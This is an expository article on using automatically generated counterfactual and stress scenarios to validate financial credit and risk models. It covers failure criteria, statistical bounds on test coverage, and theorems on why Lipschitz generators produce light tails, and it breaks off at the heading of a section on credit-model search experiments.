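# Automatically generated counterfactual scenarios in financial model risk management, and whether they catch failures of deployed models

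## Model risk and counterfactual scenarios

In model risk management, a bank, insurer or investment firm checks, approves, limits and monitors the models it relies on. One way to test a model is to see how it responds to a counterfactual scenario, which is a constructed alternative to what happened or to what forecasters expect. The alternative may be as small as a different salary on one loan application or as large as a worldwide recession. Risk staff long wrote these scenarios by hand. Software can now generate thousands of them, which raises the question of whether a model that does well on invented scenarios will also do well with real customers and markets.

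Financial firms use models to turn data into numbers or decisions. A fraud model flags card payments for review, a loss model estimates how much a portfolio could lose in a bad week, and a trading model chooses what to buy and sell. A credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, or fail to repay as agreed. Lenders use this probability to price loans, set aside money for losses and calculate how much capital regulation requires (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026, *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*). A credit score is often the same probability on another scale. In an example from *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020), a score of 600 means odds of 20 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and every additional 15 points doubles the odds. An error in the probability therefore leads to errors in the score, the interest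 rate and the capital.

### Checks before and during use

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, including the consequences of decisions based on their output. The risk grows with the complexity of the model, the number of its assumptions, the size of the portfolio and the importance of the model's purpose. Even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if staff apply it to something it does not fit.

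In validation, experts independent of a model's developers check whether the model performs as expected and identify its limits. They normally do this before the model is first used. A firm with an urgent need may use the model sooner, but the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is finished. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with actual results, such as the predicted and actual numbers of defaults. Ongoing monitoring follows the model after launch, as products, clients and markets change.

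The agencies treat outcomes analysis and monitoring as components of validation in a broad sense. Before launch, a validator can run outcomes analysis on past data, but has only that data and invented cases to work with. Evidence about the model's own decisions comes after launch, and in lending it can take a long time. The default flag that Brunholm and colleagues predict covers the twelve months after each observation date, so a lender needs a full year to learn how good a batch of predictions was. Generated scenarios are attractive because they require no such wait, but they lack the real outcomes that make outcomes analysis convincing.

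### AUC, calibration, value at risk and expected shortfall

Four measures recur throughout the evidence on these tests. Two of them describe predictions about individual borrowers, and two describe losses on portfolios.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks borrowers by their risk of default. It is the share of all pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who did not in which the model gave the defaulter the higher probability of default, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a model assigned 30% and 10% to two borrowers who defaulted, and 20%, 5% and 2% to three who repaid, it ordered five of the six pairs correctly (all but 10% against 20%), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

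Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns 4% to each of 1,000 borrowers, about 40 should default. If 80 do, the true risk was twice the stated one. AUC does not measure this error, because rescaling the probabilities without changing their order leaves AUC unchanged, as *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves. Doubling all five probabilities in the example above leaves AUC at 0.83 but improves the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.19. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, so lower is better. A lender whose model ranks borrowers well can still charge all of them too little. Developers often skip the calibration check. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites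 a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a figure for discrimination (ranking ability) and only 36% with one for calibration.

A model can get worse on one performance measure while improving on another. Brunholm and colleagues' main model, built on data from a Danish lender's customers, had an AUC of 0.8996 on test borrowers from 2017 to 2019 and 0.8901 on borrowers from 2021 to 2024. It ranked the later borrowers slightly less well, as usually happens on later data. Its Brier score improved from 0.0076 to 0.0062. A lower default rate in the later years could produce that improvement even if the model were no better, so the score is hard to compare across periods.

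Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Expected shortfall (ES, also called CVaR) is the average loss in the cases at or beyond value at risk. Both terms appear in the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank capital. If a portfolio has 100 equally likely results tomorrow, and the five worst are losses of $10 million, $12 million, $14 million, $18 million and $46 million, then at the 95% level its value at risk is $10 million and its expected shortfall is $20 million. If the worst loss were $146 million instead, value at risk would stay at $10 million, but expected shortfall would double to $40 million. The market-risk rules published by the Bank for International Settlements require banks with internal models to compute expected shortfall every day at the 97.5%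 level, which means averaging over the worst 2.5% of results.

Banks check value-at-risk models by backtesting, a form of outcomes analysis that compares daily profits and losses with the model's estimates. If a 95% model is correct, losses should exceed value at risk on about five trading days in 100. Fifteen such days would suggest that the model underestimates risk.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

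In research on explaining automated decisions, a counterfactual is the nearest input that changes a model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with an applicant who earned £30,000 and did not get a loan, but would have got one with an income of £45,000. Finding such a case is an optimisation problem, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write in essence as:

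*minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ ∈ P*

Here *x* is the real application, *x′* is the altered one, *d* is a measure of the distance between them, *h* is the model's decision, and *P* is the set of cases that meet the plausibility constraints (the conditions a case must satisfy to be possible). The answer describes only the model, so it requires no theory of why people default and gives no reason to think that an extra £15,000 would make this applicant a safer borrower.

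In stress testing, by contrast, a counterfactual is an alternative to a baseline forecast. In the baseline of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, US unemployment rises to 4.6% and then declines. In the severely adverse scenario, it peaks at 10%, while share prices fall by about 58% and house prices by 30%. The Federal Reserve says neither path is its forecast. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) explicitly adopts this usage and disclaims any causal meaning.

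The most demanding meaning is the causal one, which is what would have happened to the same person or market if someone had changed one thing and all its effects had followed. Karimi and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, where a model grants a loan if salary plus five times the balance is at least $225,000. The nearest-input method gives two ways to qualify, a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the extra $10,000 adds $3,000 to the balance.

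The calculation behind that answer has three steps. Abduction finds the part of this person's savings that salary doesn't explain. Since 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, the other $2,500 of the balance comes from elsewhere. Action sets the salary to $85,000. Prediction then recomputes everything that depends on salary, which gives savings of $25,500 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000, and a total of exactly $225,000.

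All of this depends on the savings equation being right, which data may be unable to settle. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) construct two sets of equations that make the same predictions for every observation and every possible experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to a given individual. A researcher would need to observe the same individual under both the actual and the counterfactual conditions to choose between them.

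Most financial methods use one of the two non-causal meanings. Tests of credit models generally look for a nearby application that changes the decision, and tests of market and economic loss models generally depart from a baseline. Causal versions have begun to appear. *Amortized Interventional Forecasting for Multivariate CIR Processes* (2026) treats a stress test as an intervention that forces one borrower's credit spread (the extra yield that lenders demand for its risk) to a stressed level, and predicts how other borrowers' spreads respond. Thumm and Ontaneda Mijares (2025), in *Towards Causal Market Simulators*, argue that existing market generators lack causal reasoning, and they tested their own alternative on artificial series with a known causal structure. The distinction affects how to interpret results, because a non-causal test can raise an applicant's salary and leave the savings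 unchanged. That can be a fair test of a decision rule even if a lender would seldom see such an applicant.

### How a generated test works

Whatever the meaning, an automated test runs through much the same sequence:

1. **Choose a target.** The tester picks a model and a kind of failure to look for.
2. **Generate.** A program called a generator produces altered applications, price histories or economic paths.
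3. **Filter.** The tester discards scenarios that break a plausibility constraint, such as a loan instalment that does not match the amount, rate and term.
4. **Run the model** on the scenarios that remain.
5. **Apply a failure criterion,** the rule that decides whether an output counts as wrong.
6. **Act.** The firm corrects, recalibrates or replaces the model, restricts its use, or monitors it more closely.

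Soleimani's study implements most of this chain. A language model starts from International Monetary Fund projections for each of the G7 economies and writes a severe scenario with figures for growth, inflation and the policy interest rate. Software then rejects incoherent scenarios; 838 of 840 passed for one language model and 744 of 840 for a smaller one. Further code converts each scenario's distance from the projections into portfolio losses and reports value at risk and expected shortfall as multiples of their ordinary levels. The study shows how much a portfolio might lose under stated assumptions, but it has no step that checks whether the loss model is right.

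The filter is important because an unconstrained search can return impossible values. When Wachter and colleagues first searched for counterfactuals in the records of US law students, the program produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and fractional values for a race variable that could only be 0 or 1. Most of these errors disappeared when they restricted that variable to whole values and divided each change by the variable's normal spread. A combination of values can also be impossible even when each value is plausible alone. Hashemi and Fathi tested for such combinations by training a second model to distinguish generated applications from real ones. Only 12% of their simplest counterfactual examples escaped detection, but 49% did after they made the program draw related features together.

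Generators fall into three broad families. The oldest, perturbation and search, changes a real case, checks how the model responds, keeps the promising changes and repeats. Hashemi and Fathi's program is a genetic algorithm that maintains a population of altered applications. It scores each one by how far it shifts the model's output, with penalties for changing many features or changing them a lot. It then mixes the features of high scorers, randomly replaces some values with values from real applications, and continues until the decision flips. The program needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models whose inner workings the tester cannot see.

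Learned generators are programs fitted to data, usually neural networks that turn random noise into realistic records. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces artificial records, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training ends when the discriminator can do little better than guess. A diffusion model is trained by adding noise to real records in small steps and fitting a network to reverse each step. The network can then start from pure noise and work back to a new record. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) adapts a GAN to take a real record and a desired output and return a counterfactual example directly. The adapted GAN can produce a batch of examples in one pass, whereas a search has to start again for every case. However, it depends on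 the historical data used to train it, which limits how far its scenarios can depart from that data.

Language models, the newest family of scenario generators, write scenarios from instructions. They don't have to be fitted to a database of Italian banking crises before a tester can ask for one. The tester receives both a story and a table of numbers, though the numbers may not be reliable.

Some methods belong to more than one family. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, starts with a large loss and works backwards to its causes. The method relies on a mathematical result that when a large loss occurs, its causes tend to cluster around the few most likely combinations that could produce it. It locates those combinations and stretches observed data towards more extreme versions of them. Deo argues that hand-picked scenarios can miss dangerous combinations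 or focus on shocks too implausible to matter. Automation alone does not solve this problem, since in some of Deo's experiments on model financial networks, the rival generators produced no stressed samples.

### Why a test needs a failure criterion

Hashemi and Fathi ran their program on a default model for German loans and flipped the model's decision for all 400 test applicants, changing 2.35 features on average. The flips are weak evidence of errors, because any model that sorts applicants into two groups has a boundary between them, and a thorough search will find changes that cross it. One applicant's predicted probability of default rose from 13% to 59% when the purpose of the loan changed from household appliances to a new car and the applicant's property changed from savings or life insurance to unknown. Nobody can check whether the model overestimated the increase in risk, because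 the altered applicant does not exist and has no repayment record.

The tester has no source of correct answers, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Studies that borrow from computer security often avoid this problem by assuming that a small change to a case leaves the true answer the same. That assumption is reasonable when a few pixels change in an image of a cat, but it needs an argument when the case is a loan application. Testers of financial models have four main substitutes for the missing answer.

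Invariance tests check that a model's output stays the same when its input changes in a way that should not matter. They are a form of metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. The method checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should when the input changes, so the tester does not need to know the correct output. In a standard example, also used in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), swapping a word for a synonym should not alter a program's judgement of a text's mood. In lending, the natural candidates for such tests are characteristics that should not affect the decision. Hashemi and Fathi flipped 105 of the 400 decisions by changing only age, sex and marital status, or foreign-worker status. A lender that has ruled out any role for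 those characteristics can call these 105 cases failures, but it could not say the same of all 400.

A known rule can specify the direction in which a model's output should move. For example, more debt should not make a borrower look safer if all else is equal. Such rules are easy to write but sometimes wrong. In the model of Brunholm and colleagues, having more money three months ago raises the predicted risk of default if today's balance is the same, because the borrower's balance has fallen since then. A test that enforced the common-sense rule that more available money always lowers risk would mark this sensible behaviour as a fault.

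With a **loss limit**, the firm decides in advance how large a loss it can bear, and a scenario fails if its loss exceeds that limit. This test suits portfolios and trading strategies. It is less useful for validating models, because a breach may mean only that the loss model has correctly reported a risky position.

A **simulated truth** is an artificial market or population in which the right answer is known by construction. The tester compares the model's output with that answer. This is the only one of the four that measures error directly, but the measurement applies to the real world only to the extent that the artificial one resembles it.

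A pass is weaker evidence than a failure under any of these rules. *Gimitest* (2026) describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a credit model that gave every applicant the same score would pass every invariance test but be useless.

### Kinds of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The tail is the rare, extreme part of a distribution, where the largest losses lie.

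| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable decisions | A trivial edit to an application turns approval into refusal | Invariance |
| Decay under distribution shift | A model built in good years ranks borrowers badly in a recession | Later outcomes, or a simulated truth |
| Underestimated tail losses | Losses pass 99% value at risk on five days in 100 | Backtesting, or a simulated truth |
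| Unequal treatment | Changing only the applicant's sex changes the decision | Invariance |
| Memorised history | A trading model does well on a past crash because its training data contained the outcome | Altered histories, or data from after training |
| Errors of implementation or use | Staff enter monthly income where the model expects annual income | A known rule applied to the live system |

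Invariance tests suit unstable decisions and unequal treatment because they compare a model's outputs with each other, so the tester needs no facts about the world. Decay and tail losses are harder to test for, because a validator can invent a recession but cannot know how real borrowers would have behaved in it without assuming much of what the test is meant to find out. Replaying past crises, a different safeguard, is less reliable because the model may have memorised what happened in them.

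Errors of implementation and use often lie outside the model that validators examine. If they test a clean copy while the live system receives its data through a faulty connection, no scenario run on the copy will reveal the fault. Similarly, scenarios run on a sound mortgage model will not reveal that a business unit is applying it to credit cards.

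## Mathematical limits on what generated scenarios cover

When a validator runs a credit model on 10,000 generated scenarios and finds no failure, the result supports a precise claim about the generator's scenarios but a much weaker one about real borrowers and markets. The strength of the second claim depends on how closely the generator matches reality, and there are theorems about where several common kinds of generator fail to match it.

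### What a clean test proves

Suppose a generator draws scenarios independently from a fixed distribution *Q*, and the model fails on a share *p* of that distribution. Each scenario passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The usual convention rules out any *p* for which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that survives, *U*, solves

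*(1 − U)^N = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 clean scenarios, *U* is about 0.0003, so the validator can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than three in 10,000 of the generator's scenarios. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves the exact formula for software that reads financial documents. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits the approximation, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, bounding the failure rate below 10% takes 29 clean trials, below 1% takes 299 and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

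The formula assumes that the scenarios played no part in building or correcting the model. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have calibrated a system to pass the test. If a bank finds 12 failures, retrains the model on them and reruns the same 10,000 scenarios, a clean second run does not justify the figure of 0.0003, so the bank needs to test the retrained model on new scenarios.

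The bound also assumes that the scenarios are independent. Suppose the 10,000 scenarios consist of 100 small variations on each of 100 loan applications, and the variations on any one application nearly always pass or fail together. The test then contains about 100 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. A validator who checks several failure criteria at once also needs a looser bound for each one. One safe method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the criteria. With ten criteria, each gets 0.5%, and the bound for each rises from 3/*N* to about 5.3/*N*.

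### From generated scenarios to real ones

All of this concerns *Q*. A bank wants to know about *P*, the distribution of cases that the model will meet in use. The link between them is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

*δ = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|*

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. One such event is *F*, the set of all scenarios that the failure criterion would mark as failures. The gap for *F* can't exceed the largest gap, so *P*(*F*) ≤ *Q*(*F*) + *δ*. Adding the result of the clean test gives, with 95% confidence,

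*P(F) ≤ 3/N + δ*

With *N* = 10,000 and *δ* = 0.02, the bound is 0.0203, which is 68 times the figure for the generator's own scenarios. A million clean scenarios would still leave it at 0.020003, because more samples reduce only the first term.

The second term cannot be made smaller without further information about where *P* and *Q* differ. If 2% of real months belong to a kind of crisis that the generator never produces, and the generator reproduces the other 98% perfectly, the distance is 0.02. A model that fails in every one of those crisis months and nowhere else will pass every generated scenario, but its real failure rate will be 2%, equal to the full distance.

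A distance of 0.02 can matter in finance because risk measures often depend on low-probability outcomes. A generator at that distance could omit four-fifths of the worst 2.5% of results, the part that banks' expected shortfall measures. The bound also does not limit the size of the omitted losses. A generator that matched reality except for omitting the worst 0.1% of outcomes would have a *δ* of only 0.001, but it would miss the largest losses.

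Distribution shift can add to the distance between *Q* and the future. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance between *Q* and the past plus the distance between the past and the future. A better generator reduces only the first term, so the second remains even if *Q* matches the past perfectly.

A tester who knows the form of the mismatch can correct part of it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which covers testing AI systems for safety-related uses, sorts test cases into classes and reweights the results by each class's modelled probability. Suppose half of 10,000 scenarios are crises, and the model fails on 40 of the 5,000 crises and five of the 5,000 calm cases. The raw failure rate is 0.45%. If crises really make up 5% of months, the reweighted rate is 0.05 × 0.8% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%. This works for classes that the generator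 produces too often or too rarely, but a class it never produces has no failure rate to reweight. The weights are also estimates.

### Sampling and search

The rule of three applies when the generator samples scenarios without regard to how the model responds. A search such as Hashemi and Fathi's instead uses the model's responses to choose what to try next. One example from a search is enough to prove that a failure exists, but the share of searches that find one mostly reflects how thoroughly the program searched. A lender that finds a damaging combination of income, debt and loan term this way doesn't know whether one applicant in 50 or one in 50 million resembles it.

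Sampling has the opposite weakness, since it can estimate a failure rate but easily misses rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing 313 independent test prompts without a single failure. A search that uses the model's responses to move towards likely failures may find the same problem in far fewer attempts. If it finds nothing, however, failures may still exist in a region it did not test, and the rule of three gives no bound on their rate because the attempts were not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

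A tester can combine the two by searching for a dangerous region and then estimating how often real cases fall in it, but the estimate still requires a good model of *P*. Search has an advantage over a learned generator because it can find scenarios unlike any in the historical data. A plausibility constraint can remove that advantage, since a filter trained on the same history, like Hashemi and Fathi's, may reject a new kind of event because it is new.

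### The size of the training sample

In *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025) studied how much a risk manager can learn about a market by generating more data from a learned generator. They point out that 30 years of daily returns provide only about 7,500 observations, while a generator may have to model thousands of companies together, and that older observations may no longer be relevant.

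Their theory covers U-statistics, a family of averages that includes the sample mean, variance and covariance. Let *θ* be the true value of such a statistic. A generator trained on *n* real observations has its own value of the statistic, which differs from the truth by an amount *a*. The theory assumes independent observations from one distribution, with enough finite moments. It also assumes that *a* shrinks as some power of *n*, so that more real data makes a better generator. Now compute the statistic on *m* generated observations and ask how likely the answer is to fall within a tolerance *b* of the truth. Cetingoz and Lehalle's bound implies

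*probability ≈ Φ((a + b)√m / s) − Φ((a − b)√m / s)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* measures the spread of the statistic. The bound limits the error of this approximation to a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*m*.

Suppose a market's true mean daily return is 0.04%, the generator's is 0.06%, and daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. An error of 0.02 percentage points is unremarkable, because the mean of 7,500 such returns has a standard error of about 0.012 points. With 100 generated days, the estimated mean has about an 8% chance of being within 0.01 points of the true mean. The chance rises to 24% with 2,500 days, then falls to 16% with 10,000 and below 0.1% with 100,000, because the estimate converges to the generator's mean of 0.06% rather than the market's 0.04%.

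By the paper's corollary, if the generator's error is larger than the tolerance, the chance of landing within the tolerance goes to zero as the generated sample grows. The published version includes the case where the two are equal in this result, but the formula gives one half there. If the error is smaller, the chance goes to one, so generating more data helps.

Cetingoz and Lehalle's mathematics shows that excessive generation preserves an existing bias, although they conclude that it introduces one. The error *a* comes from the *n* real observations and stays the same however many artificial ones are generated. The average squared error of the estimate, which is *a*² + *s*²/*m* for a mean, keeps falling as *m* grows. The harm is that users will think the estimate is more accurate than it is, since an ordinary confidence interval computed from a million generated days would be extremely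 narrow and would almost certainly exclude the true value.

Cetingoz and Lehalle say the result can be extended to value at risk and expected shortfall. They also mention a rule of thumb from bootstrapping (resampling real observations) of generating about as many points as the original sample contains, but this is a convention, and their theorem does not identify it as the best number. They also cite work by Angelopoulos and colleagues that uses a correction term to produce wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately. This seems the better approach for a validator, because it shows the uncertainty without limiting how many scenarios the generator can produce.

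The same paper identifies a gap in coverage that simply checking whether generated returns look realistic would not reveal. Generators usually learn by reducing the overall distance between artificial and real data, which favors getting the largest movements right. Cetingoz and Lehalle cite a theorem for the simplest case, in which the data are Gaussian and the generator is linear with *k* noise inputs. The best generator by this standard reproduces the *k* independent patterns of movement with the highest variance and omits the rest. A strategy that buys some shares and sells similar ones may depend mainly on the omitted patterns, so it would look almost free of risk in the generated scenarios.

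Standard portfolio construction makes the problem worse because it divides each pattern's expected return by that pattern's variance. Cetingoz and Lehalle derive the error that results when a generator slightly mixes the direction of one pattern with that of the dominant pattern. The error is proportional to (1/*λ*₁ − 1/*λ*ₖ)², where *λ*₁ is the variance of the dominant pattern and *λ*ₖ that of the other. If the dominant variance is 100 and expected returns are equal, the same small mistake produces an error about 1,100 times as large for a pattern with a variance of 1 as for one with a variance of 25.

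### Why Gaussian noise produces light tails

The random noise that most learned generators start from is Gaussian, and the network that transforms it is normally Lipschitz, which means that there is a limit to how much it can stretch distances. For some finite number *L*,

*|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y*

Networks have this property because each layer multiplies its inputs by finite weights and then applies a function of limited slope. Developers also try to keep *L* small, since a large *L* makes training unstable.

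Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so that large moves are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. In a typical model the probability of a loss above *t* falls as a power of *t*. To produce an output at distance *t* from its value at zero noise, a Lipschitz network needs noise at least *t*/*L* from the origin, and Gaussian noise that far out is extremely rare. The precise result is a concentration inequality. For standard Gaussian noise *Z* and any real-valued function *f* with Lipschitz constant *L*,

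*P(|f(Z) − E f(Z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / 2L²)*

where *E f(Z)* is the average output. If *L* = 1, the chance of a deviation of 5 or more is at most about 7 in a million, and for 10 or more it is at most 4 × 10⁻²². Under a power law with exponent 3, doubling the deviation from 5 to 10 would divide its probability by only eight. The number of noise inputs does not appear in the inequality, so adding more of them gives no escape.

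The inequality dates from the 1970s, but its consequences for generators emerged later. Wiese, Knobloch and Korn (2019), in *Copula & Marginal Flows*, proved that a generator's tails cannot be heavier, up to a constant factor, than those of a stretched and shifted copy of one noise input. It follows that no network can turn Gaussian noise exactly into a Laplace distribution, even though Laplace tails are only exponential, and that uniform noise gives outputs that cannot exceed a fixed maximum. Jaini and colleagues published a general form in 2020. As Pachebat (2026) states it in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed input has a light-tailed output.

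Two papers from 2021 used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare exceedances. It describes tails by an index *ξ*, which is positive for power laws, zero for Gaussian and exponential tails, and negative for many distributions with a maximum. Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto GAN*, considered networks made of linear pieces. Far enough from the origin, such a network is a single straight line in any direction, so it stretches the Gaussian tail but keeps its shape. Oriol and Miot (2021), in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved for Lipschitz functions more generally that if the output has a tail index, the index cannot be positive. (Their version of the concentration inequality has exp(−2*t*²/*L*²), which is too strong. For *f*(*z*) = *z* and *t* = 1 it gives an upper limit of 0.27 for a probability that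 is really 0.32.)

*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) extends this limit to standard diffusion models, which had seemed a possible exception because they add fresh noise at many steps. Tam and Dunson treat the starting noise and all the later noise as one long Gaussian vector. Each step is Lipschitz, so the whole process is a Lipschitz function of that vector, with a constant no larger than the product of the constants for the individual steps. The inequality doesn't depend on dimension, so the vector's length doesn't weaken the result. They also show that replacing Gaussian noise with any log-concave noise, a class that includes uniform noise on a cube, still gives tails no heavier than exponential.

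In *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026) apply the argument to GANs, diffusion models and normalizing flows (generators that learn a reversible transformation of noise). They also extend it from single assets to portfolios. A portfolio's return is a weighted sum of asset returns. If the squares of the weights add up to no more than one, the sum satisfies the same bound, so combining assets cannot restore the missing tail.

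### How much the tail theorems matter in practice

The theorems describe what happens as losses grow without limit, whereas a bank measures risk at particular quantiles, such as the worst 1% or 2.5% of days. Engel and colleagues concede that the result "carries little force at the quantiles at which risk is measured", where moderate stretching is enough to produce losses of that size. With *L* = 10, the inequality does not restrict deviations of 10, because its right-hand side exceeds one, but it practically rules out deviations of 100. For diffusion models the constant can be enormous, since a thousand steps that each stretch distances by 1% could together stretch them by a factor of about 21,000. A generator that underestimates the worst 1% of losses may therefore have too little data or be poorly trained, and the theorem alone cannot show which is the cause.

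Yu and Yu (2026) proved in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* that a diffusion process with ordinary Gaussian noise can approach a heavy-tailed distribution in total variation as the training sample grows. This is compatible with the tail theorems, because light-tailed distributions can come arbitrarily close to a heavy-tailed one in total variation. The result is directly useful to a validator because the bound on real failure rates uses the same distance.

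The speed of convergence is less encouraging. In Yu and Yu's guarantee, the distance shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power

*−2β(γ + 1) / [4β(d + γ + 1) + d(d + 2(γ + 1))]*

apart from logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of variables, *β* measures how smooth the distribution is, and larger *γ* means lighter tails. Take *β* = 2, the smoothest case that the theorem covers, and *γ* = 2, which allows the probability of a large move to fall with the cube of its size. For one variable, it takes about ten times as much data to halve the guaranteed distance. For ten variables it takes about four million times as much. Real generators may do better, because this is an upper limit on the error and Yu and Yu leave open whether it can be improved. But the guarantee offers little comfort to a bank with 7,500 daily observations of several hundred shares.

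### What the remedies add

Researchers have several ways around the theorems. These methods differ in whether they allow larger losses than the training data contain, such as a fall in share prices twice as large as any on record, and in whether they can produce kinds of events missing from the data, such as a crisis in which two markets that had always moved in opposite directions collapse together.

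The most direct remedy is to feed the network heavier-tailed noise. Huster and colleagues draw it from the generalised Pareto distribution, whose probability of exceeding *z* is (1 + *ξz*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*), where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* is the tail index. They estimate *ξ* from the data and prove that if the network's output is unbounded above, its upper tail has the same index. Such a generator can produce losses worse than any observed, but it does so by extending the outermost linear pieces of the network, where there are few training observations. If an extreme scenario combines price moves in an unfamiliar way, that combination is a linear extrapolation unsupported by evidence.

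Heavy-tailed noise also makes learning harder. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) compares error bounds for a diffusion model with Gaussian noise and one with heavy-tailed noise. In the heavy-tailed model, the error from starting with the wrong noise distribution falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the training error grows in proportion to it. In the paper's experiments, the heavy-tailed versions were not consistently better than the Gaussian ones.

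Another approach is to transform the data. Pachebat replaces each value *x* with log(1 + |*x*|), keeping its sign, trains the generator on the results and reverses the transformation at the end. A loss of 20% is 20 times a loss of 1%, but only about four times as large after the transformation, which makes it much easier to learn. This only partly avoids the theorem. Pachebat argues that it does so because the final exponential is outside the network and is not Lipschitz, but the network must still generate the transformed data. The transformation turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is still heavier than a Gaussian tail. By the argument that Wiese, Knobloch and Korn used for the Laplace distribution, a Lipschitz network cannot reproduce such a tail exactly from Gaussian noise. After the final step, the generated tails are at most lognormal, which is lighter than any power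 law. Huster and colleagues had already shown this for generators that end with an exponential, though they call adding the exponential a significant improvement in practice.

Wiese, Knobloch and colleagues (2019), in *Quant GANs*, use a different transformation, Lambert W, for the same reason. They prove that every moment of their generator's untransformed output is finite, so the heavy tail has to come from outside the network. Transformations of this kind change the scale of each variable separately. Pachebat's does not change the dependence between variables, so if two assets never crashed together in the training data, the transformation does not lead the generator to produce scenarios in which they do.

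Extreme value theory can also supply the tail directly. Wiese, Knobloch and Korn note that the tail contains too few observations to be learned and "has to be extrapolated". In their method, the user chooses a formula for the extremes of each variable in advance, called a "tail belief", and the generator learns only the middle of each distribution and the dependence between variables. The usual formula is the generalised Pareto distribution, because for a broad class of distributions, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches it as the threshold rises.

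The estimated frequency of extreme losses can depend heavily on the index *ξ*. Suppose losses exceed 4% on one day in 100, and the scale *σ* of the excess is 1.5 percentage points. A daily loss of more than 20% then occurs about once in 38 years if *ξ* = 1/3, and about once in 120 years if *ξ* = 0.2. A sample of a few thousand days can easily leave both values plausible. This method gives a principled estimate of how large familiar kinds of losses can become, but it can't identify other possible causes of loss.

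Engel and colleagues drop the requirement that the map be continuous. Their method, semi-discrete optimal transport, divides the space of noise into equally probable cells, one for each training observation. A small step across a boundary can therefore move the output from an ordinary day to a crash without extreme stretching. The method then creates new scenarios by interpolating between observations in neighbouring cells. This preserves the frequency of past crashes well, but for a portfolio of ordinary shares, a mixture of two historical days can never lose more than the worse of the two, so no generated scenario exceeds the largest loss on record. In their test across a change of market conditions, the method performed poorly, as did simple resampling of the historical data.

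Heavier noise and an assumed tail can produce larger versions of familiar losses, and interpolation can fill the gaps between them, but none of these methods adds information about kinds of events missing from the data. Cherkaoui and colleagues similarly conclude that, for extremes in general, better training cannot make up for missing observations of the tail, and that where such observations are scarce, accurate generation needs prior knowledge or structural assumptions. In finance, that knowledge might be an economic model of how a bank run spreads, or the record of a crisis in another country.

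## Experiments that search for loan applications a credit model misjudges

Credit models are well suited to automated search because a loan application is a short list of fields, a model scores it almost instantly, and a tester can start from thousands of real cases. Researchers who search for changes that alter a model's decision nearly always find them. It is harder to establish whether anyone could submit the altered application and whether the new decision is wrong.

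### The smallest change that alters a decision

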